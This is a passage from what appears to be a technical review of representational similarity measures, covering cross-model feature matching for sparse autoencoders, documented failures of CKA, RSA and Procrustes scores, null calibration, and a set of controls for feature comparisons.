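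A stricter control is to shuffle the pairs within one topic. For 126 calendar features in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, SVCCA was 0.65 with the correct pairs and 0.07 after shuffling. This shows that individual pairs match, not just the topic as a whole. For 21 features about countries in two Gemma models, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The scores depend a good deal on how the features are paired. Pairing requires models that split text into the same tokens. Lan and colleagues also dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. This left 10–30% of the pairs in most comparisons, and removing the punctuation pairs raised the scores significantly. The high scores therefore describe a minority of features, selected because they respond to the same words,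 and are not evidence that the rest have counterparts.

The sample was also small, at about 30,000 tokens for Pythia dictionaries of 32,768 features. A feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire about three times in that sample, too few for a reliable correlation.

The high scores also have a simpler explanation. Dictionaries use decoder directions to reconstruct activation vectors. If a linear map approximately converts one model's activation vectors into the other's, the same map will tend to relate the decoder directions of features that fire on the same tokens. The scores may then reflect the two models' activation spaces more than their dictionaries.

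### Fitting a map between models

Such maps exist, at least within a family of models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted one map from a smaller model's residual stream to a larger one's and another in reverse. Each map multiplies an activation vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. They trained the maps to predict the other model's activation vectors and to undo each other.

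These maps can carry a whole SAE across. To apply the small model's SAE to an activation vector from the large model, one maps the vector down, runs the SAE and maps the reconstruction back up. Writing vectors as rows, and P↑ and P↓ for the two matrices, this amounts to a new SAE with

decoder direction = d P↑, encoder row = w P↓ᵀ

Researchers transfer decoder directions with the upward map because these directions write to the activation vector, and encoder rows with the downward map because these rows read from it. They can then compute the cosine similarity between a transferred direction and the large model's own features.

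That cosine is only as reliable as the map. Chen and colleagues tested the map by running the first layers of the small model, mapping the resulting activations into the large model, and running the large model's later layers on them. From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, the loss was 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and worse than GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, the loss was 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

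The map also can't reach every direction in a larger space. Directions mapped from Pythia-70M span at most 512 of Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions. A typical random direction in the larger space has two thirds of its squared length in such a subspace, so its cosine with any transferred feature can't exceed about 0.82. Some features transfer better than others. Chen and colleagues took directions for switching the response language in Gemma-2-2B and transferred them to Gemma-2-9B, where the directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

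### Training one dictionary for several models

Some later work avoids pairing features by giving the models a common dictionary. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps several models into a shared activation space and trains one SAE there. On matched inputs, the sets of 32 active features in any two models have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.6, so they share about 24 features. The similarity was about the same for OLMo, which was added after the SAE had been trained.

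*SharedSAE* uses a separate encoder and decoder for each of its four models, but one numbering of features for all of them. It cuts the text into stretches that every model's tokens cover exactly, so the models don't need a common tokenizer. Of the 50 text positions where a feature fires most strongly in each model, a median of 31.5 were common to all four. The median was 13.5 for dictionaries that were trained separately and then matched by correlation.

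Some of that agreement comes from training each model's features to reconstruct the other models' activation vectors. In an earlier, smaller experiment, removing this part of the training reduced the overlap from 20 positions to 10 and the correlation between activations from 0.87 to 0.70. The correlation also depends on how the features that fire are selected. A competing method, SPARC, had higher correlations than *SharedSAE* when they were selected jointly across all the models, but lower ones when they were selected separately for each model. The second comparison is fairer because joint selection forces the models' features to fire together.

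Even when models share a dictionary, a feature's meaning carries over between them better than its effect on the output. Scores for how well a description fits a feature's activations correlated at about 0.9 between models. Scores for whether the feature influences the output as described correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46, depending on how the study chose the descriptions. A label from one model is therefore a reasonable first guess in another, but ablation results need to be tested again in the new model.

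## Checking a similarity score against known failures

A researcher can compute a similarity score correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Most documented cases involve RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance, because researchers have tested these population scores for much longer than any measure of learned features. Feature measures share many of these weaknesses, and researchers can use each case to find a way to look for them.

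### Large losses that hardly change the score

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argue that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They tested measures against both standards on BERT, an early Google language model, and on small image networks.

In one test, researchers took the activations of BERT's last layer and deleted the directions in which activity varied least, then gradually deleted more. At each stage, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the remaining activations whether a sentence was positive or negative. They called the damage detectable once the distance between the original and damaged activations exceeded the distance between the activations of two BERT models trained with different random seeds.

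| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier started at 80% accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. By the time CKA detected the damage, the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

CKA is so insensitive here because it depends on squared variances. Suppose two uncorrelated units have standard deviations of 10 and 1. Deleting the second unit lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.99995, although all the information found only in that unit is lost. Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.10, out of a maximum of 1.41.

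Projection-weighted CCA, which weights directions more heavily when they account for more of a layer's activity, had the opposite weakness. It placed layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of a model with another seed than from any other layer of its own network. Procrustes distance was the best compromise. On a set of fine-tuned BERT models, all three measures, computed on ordinary sentences, also tracked differences in accuracy on unusual sentences, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.57. On a harder set, where the models differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning, no correlation exceeded 0.25.

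*ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, describes two ways to establish the right answer for such tests. Researchers can compare similarity scores with differences in the models' predictions, or they can build groups of models that are alike within each group and different between groups. The second method is easy to adapt to features, because a researcher can damage a dictionary deliberately.

Suppose a dictionary has 3,000 features, and the 1,000 strongest hold 90% of the activation energy. Replacing the other 2,000 with unrelated features lowers the energy-weighted average of match scores from 1 to about 0.9, and the unweighted average to about a third. If two dictionaries trained from different seeds score 0.85 on the weighted average, replacing two thirds of the features would look like a smaller change than retraining with a new seed.

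### Moving a score without changing the output

CKA had become the usual choice by 2022. That year, in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues proved that shifting a single input's activation vector far enough can bring the CKA between the original and altered activations close to zero. With 10,000 inputs and 100 equally variable units, their formula gives a limit of about 0.001. The shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to it.

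Researchers retrained an image network to produce whatever CKA scores they wanted between its layers, using a second training term to keep its outputs close to the original ones. The network's accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% after they made all its layers look alike under CKA, and 85.4% after they made the layers look as different as possible. They also made the table of scores form a picture of a Christmas tree or a sword, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

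A plot of the last layer of one retrained network showed that training had moved the activations for a group of images from one class away from all the others. CKA was therefore responding to a real change, but that change hardly affected the output.

Such manipulation takes deliberate effort, and ordinary data may not produce anything as extreme. When Khaous and Wisniewski compared 27 representations of speech in 2026, RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance ranked them almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. After they excluded the untrained networks and an image model, which are the easiest to tell apart from the rest, the correlations for the remaining 16 fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

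Activation similarity is also sensitive to extreme values. Two features that fire at 1 on the same 100 tokens have a similarity of 1. If one of them also fires at 30 on a single extra token, the similarity falls to 0.32. Extreme values can also raise the score. Two features that each fire at 1 on 100 separate tokens, and at 100 on one shared token, have a similarity of 0.99. The extreme activations that language models produce at the start of a text can have this effect, so a useful check is to recompute the score without the few tokens that contribute most to it.

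The retraining experiment is also relevant to dictionaries that researchers train to agree with one another. If the training objective rewards a high score on a measure, that score is weak evidence of anything else, so the comparison needs a second measure that was not used in training.

### The same score for differently organised units

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual similarity scores change when a task is divided differently among a network's units. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In some of them, an extra training term made the units that responded most strongly to the same digit respond more alike, so that the units formed specialised clusters. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%.

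They measured the reorganisation by treating each unit as a point whose position depends on its responses, so that units with similar responses lie close together. They then used Gromov–Wasserstein distance to compare the distances between units in one network with those in another. The table shows how similar each kind of network was to the ordinary ones, averaged over 20 seeds.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
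|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (R²) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| arrangement of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant. The population scores fell only slightly when Bertram and colleagues made the extra term five times as strong. CKA was then 0.936, while their own measure was down to 0.284.

The earlier rotated dictionary was a mathematical construction, but this experiment shows that training can also reorganise units while leaving the population scores nearly unchanged. The effect of the reorganisation on the networks' behaviour is less clear. The clustered networks relied on more distinct sets of units for different digits. Their average accuracy on heavily blurred images was lower (28.2% against 31.8%), but the difference was not significant at any single level of blur. The extra term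 also sharpened the units' responses and changed their connections, so Bertram and colleagues can't say which change was responsible.

Their measure isn't a good substitute for feature matching, because it uses only the distances within each population. A dictionary with ten clusters of digit features and another with ten equally spaced clusters of language features could get a perfect score. For features, soft matching or a direct pairing is a better complement to CKA.

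Bertram and colleagues also compared small samples of neurons from the mouse retina and visual cortex with the full recordings. RSA and CKA were close to their maximum even for a random 5% of the neurons. It is easy to run the same test on a dictionary by comparing a random 5% of its features with the full set. If the score is still close to its maximum, removing the other 95% barely affects it, so a high score can't support a claim that two dictionaries share most of their features.

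### Choosing what to compare

Before running any measure, someone has to decide which inputs to include and how to group them. In Khaous and Wisniewski's vowel study, described earlier, changing the categories changed the result by 0.146 on average, more than twice the 0.0545 advantage they were trying to measure.

The figure of 0.146 comes from English, which has 28 categories in their data. They drew five categories at random, 500 times, and compared the results of different draws. Two researchers who tested different vowels could easily have disagreed about which representation was better.

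Larger sets gave the same average advantage, but the standard deviation across draws fell from 0.144 with five categories to 0.047 with twelve and 0.023 with twenty. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since any two sets of 20 out of 28 share at least 12 categories. The effect is therefore large only for small sets, but these do occur in practice, as with Spanish, which has only five vowel categories in the same data.

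Coarse categories also made weak models look better. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.1225 on average, while the six strongest gained only 0.0284. Comparing features by document instead of by token may have a similar effect, because a wide window hides the distinctions that a poor match gets wrong.

Researchers often discard very short vowels, which are hard to measure. In Polish, the one language where the spectral features were ahead, raising the minimum length from 0 to 100 milliseconds shrank their lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had expected that comparing the categories of the discarded and kept vowels would predict how much a cut-off changed the result. Across the fifteen languages, the correlation between that comparison and the actual effect was only 0.12, so the comparison can't replace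 repeating the analysis with several cut-offs.

In feature comparisons, the choice of text matters most for rare features, whose scores depend on the few tokens where they happen to fire.

### Scores that rise with size

Two unrelated representations can also score well above zero if they have many units and the sample is small. Each unit in one correlates slightly with each unit in the other by chance, and CKA adds up the squares of all these correlations, so they can't cancel. If both representations have d independent, equally variable units and n inputs, their expected CKA is roughly

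d / (n + d)

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) can give unrelated features a high score when there are few inputs. For two independent sets of p random units with equal variance, measured on n inputs, the baseline score is about p/(n + p). With 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.43 for 768 units and 0.80 for 4,096 units, so the wider pair looks more alike although neither pair is related. Real units vary unequally, which lowers the baseline, and more inputs lower it further. With 768 random units and 100,000 inputs, it is below 0.01.

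Picking the best of many similarity scores inflates the result, just as picking the best match among random directions does. Comparing every layer of a 12-layer network with every layer of a 24-layer one gives 288 scores to choose from.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct both effects with a method they call null calibration. The steps are:

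1. Compute the score on the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one representation, so that its rows no longer correspond to the other's, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle, for example 200 times, and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)), where s is the original score.

If τ is 0.43, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 0.12, while a perfect score stays at 1. For a best score over many layers, every layer must use the same shuffle, and the search for the best pair must be repeated after each shuffle.

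They used this calibration to re-examine the Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 claim that networks come to represent the world in the same way as they become more capable. Part of the evidence was that larger language models score as more similar to image models. Across 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after it. The correlation for Procrustes distance, the best compromise in the 2021 tests, fell further, from 0.89 to 0.39.

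The correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours. This measure takes the ten inputs closest to a given input in each representation and counts how many are the same. Its chance level depends on the number of neighbours, not the number of units, and is only about 0.01 here. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall distances.

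The remaining correlation of 0.45 for CKA is moderate, so calibration weakens the evidence for global convergence without ruling it out. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, add that the disagreement arises partly because the criteria differ in strictness. Sharing neighbours is a much weaker requirement than sharing a whole geometry, and calibration doesn't turn evidence for one into evidence for the other.

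For features, the greater danger is that searching for a match can find one by chance. Suppose one dictionary has 5,000 unrelated features that each fire on one random token in a 10,000-token sample. A feature in another dictionary that also fires once has a 39% chance of sharing its token with at least one of them, which would give a correlation of exactly 1. Repeating the whole search on shuffled tokens shows that such matches can arise by chance, because it produces about as many of them.

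The shuffle has to preserve the structure of the text. Suppose a dataset has 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and two unrelated features each fire throughout ten random documents. The features will share at least two documents about a quarter of the time. If they share exactly two, their phi coefficient is 0.11, which is 35 standard deviations above the mean from shuffling individual tokens. Shuffling whole documents instead shows that this much overlap often occurs by chance.

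Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that grouped samples need such restricted shuffles. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, uses another version that slides one sequence along the other and moves the part that falls off the end back to the front. This keeps neighbouring samples together, so it would also suit features that fire in long runs, such as those for computer code.

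### How much these failures count against the scores

Some of these problems can be fixed, as when calibration corrects an inflated baseline, but others are built into the measure. CKA ignores rotations by definition, so calibration can't make it sensitive to them. The right response in that case is to make a narrower claim or use another measure.

The researchers who documented the failures mostly take this view. Davari and colleagues write that they don't intend to cast doubt on CKA, and they recommend using several measures whose meaning is clear. Bertram and colleagues say their results "delimit" what the scores can support. RSA and CKA remain useful for questions about readable information.

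Almudévar and Ortega give a reason to treat high and low scores differently. If two representations contain exactly the same information about their inputs, they can support the same tasks, provided that information can be extracted. But two networks can do the same task and differ in everything the task doesn't need, so a low score is poor evidence that they behave differently. A high score is better evidence that they behave similarly, but actual scores are never perfect, and the remaining difference may involve information the task needs, as it did when Ding and colleagues deleted directions from BERT.

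Some questions can't be answered from activations alone. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) examines how fine-tuning changes the last layer of a model, where the change for each example is the product of the activations and the output error. Two tasks with identical activations but errors on different output tokens therefore push the weights in unrelated directions. In a test with fixed prompts and varying answer words, activations alone picked the best source of training data 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a method that included the errors picked it 66.7% of the time. Activation-based scores did well when the tasks differed more naturally, and Sweeney doesn't claim that CKA is uninformative in general.

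### A procedure for features

The six checks below apply to any of the feature measures. But decoder cosines don't depend on a corpus, so they need only the first two checks and a varied matching threshold.

| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| positive control | misaligned tokens, wrong signs, a measure that penalises harmless changes | problems that affect only rare or hard-to-match features |
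| negative control | a high score that unrelated features would also get | confusion between features more alike than those in the control |
| held-out corpus | matches that fit one sample by luck | a bias that both corpora share |
| split-half ceiling | a low score caused by too little data | an error that repeats in both halves |
| varied threshold | a conclusion that depends on one cut-off | losses that occurred before the cut-off applied |
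| resampling by document | false precision from treating tokens as independent | variation between seeds, and any constant bias |

The simplest positive control compares a dictionary with a renumbered copy of itself, which should score 1. Khaous and Wisniewski did the equivalent with their vowel reference and got 0.99997. This control mainly tests the code. A more demanding one uses features known to recur, such as the stable ones in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, most of which should score well on a measure of firing. Researchers can also split a feature artificially, by dividing its firings between two copies, and check whether their pairing rule finds both copies.

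Negative controls give a baseline score, which is rarely zero. In the vowel study, untrained speech networks scored 0.50, and an image model that received pictures of the sound scored 0.33. The trained models' 0.90 was therefore about 80% of the way from the untrained networks' score to a perfect score, and the spectral features' 0.85 was about 71%. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a baseline for TopK dictionaries. If two unrelated selections each contain k of d features, their expected Jaccard overlap is about k/(2d − k), or 0.067 when one feature in eight fires.

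Random decoders and shuffled matches, as in Li's ablation tests, are good first controls, but they can be too easy. A score that separates "Monday" from random directions may still fail to separate it from "Tuesday". Trained dictionaries don't always beat random controls, either. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained SAEs on explanation scores, classification from a few features, and causal edits.

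A held-out test finds matches on one set of texts and scores them on another. This would remove the accidental matches between features that fire only once, since nothing would make those features fire together again. The same separation helps whenever a comparison involves selecting the highest-scoring option. In the vowel study, letting each model use its best layer accounted for 46% of the models' margin over spectral features, which have only one layer.

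Both corpora must be large enough for the measure. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA became stable with 10,000 images, but a version of CKA that responds mainly to close neighbours needed 30,000. This suggests that local measures can depend more on the particular inputs, even though they have lower chance levels, as the neighbour counts showed.

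A split-half ceiling shows how high a score could be if two features were the same. It matters for quantities that researchers estimate from a sample, such as a feature's average effect on the output. Raw activations have no measurement noise, because a fixed feature gives the same activation every time it processes the same text. Suppose the effects on single inputs have length one and an average cosine of 0.1 with each other. Averages over two separate sets of 32 inputs then have a cosine of about 0.78. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts this to the value expected for two sets of 64, which is 0.88. Two features with identical average effects, measured on separate sets of 64 inputs, would therefore score about 0.88, so a score of 0.85 would be close to the ceiling.

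Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, compared brain responses from eight people who viewed natural scenes in a scanner. Brain regions with more reliable signals also agreed more from person to person, so low agreement in other regions could partly reflect noise.

The ceiling also depends on how a study divides its data. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divided 15 test variants between selecting features and evaluating them. Split-half reliability was 0.80 with five variants for selection and ten for evaluation, but 0.68 when those numbers were swapped. A high ceiling doesn't show that a measurement is right. Khaous and Wisniewski's vowel reference had a median reliability of 0.997, but they note that if the software consistently misread a resonance, both halves would contain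 the same mistake.

Thresholds to vary include the activation that counts as firing, the cosine that counts as a match and the minimum number of firings. Sometimes the choice doesn't matter, as with the encoder–decoder cut-off in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. TopK dictionaries also have a built-in cut-off. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that features close to this cut-off can stop firing when somebody rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning, and that this happens mostly to rare features. Varying the firing threshold afterwards can't recover those activations, so a researcher would have to look at the encoder's values from before the TopK rule.

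Resampling by document means repeatedly drawing whole documents at random, with replacement, and recomputing the score each time. A wide spread in the scores indicates that a few documents have a large influence, so resampling also helps detect the kind of outlier that moved CKA. If the first dictionary's features were matched on the same documents, the matching should be redone for each resample.

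This doesn't measure how much the result would change with new dictionaries. Five seeds give ten pairs of dictionaries, but each dictionary appears in four of those pairs, so the ten scores aren't independent. Ding and colleagues left out significance tests between measures on two of their benchmarks for a similar reason. An interval for a claim about a training method has to account for variation between seeds. If there are only a few seeds, using more text doesn't fix that.
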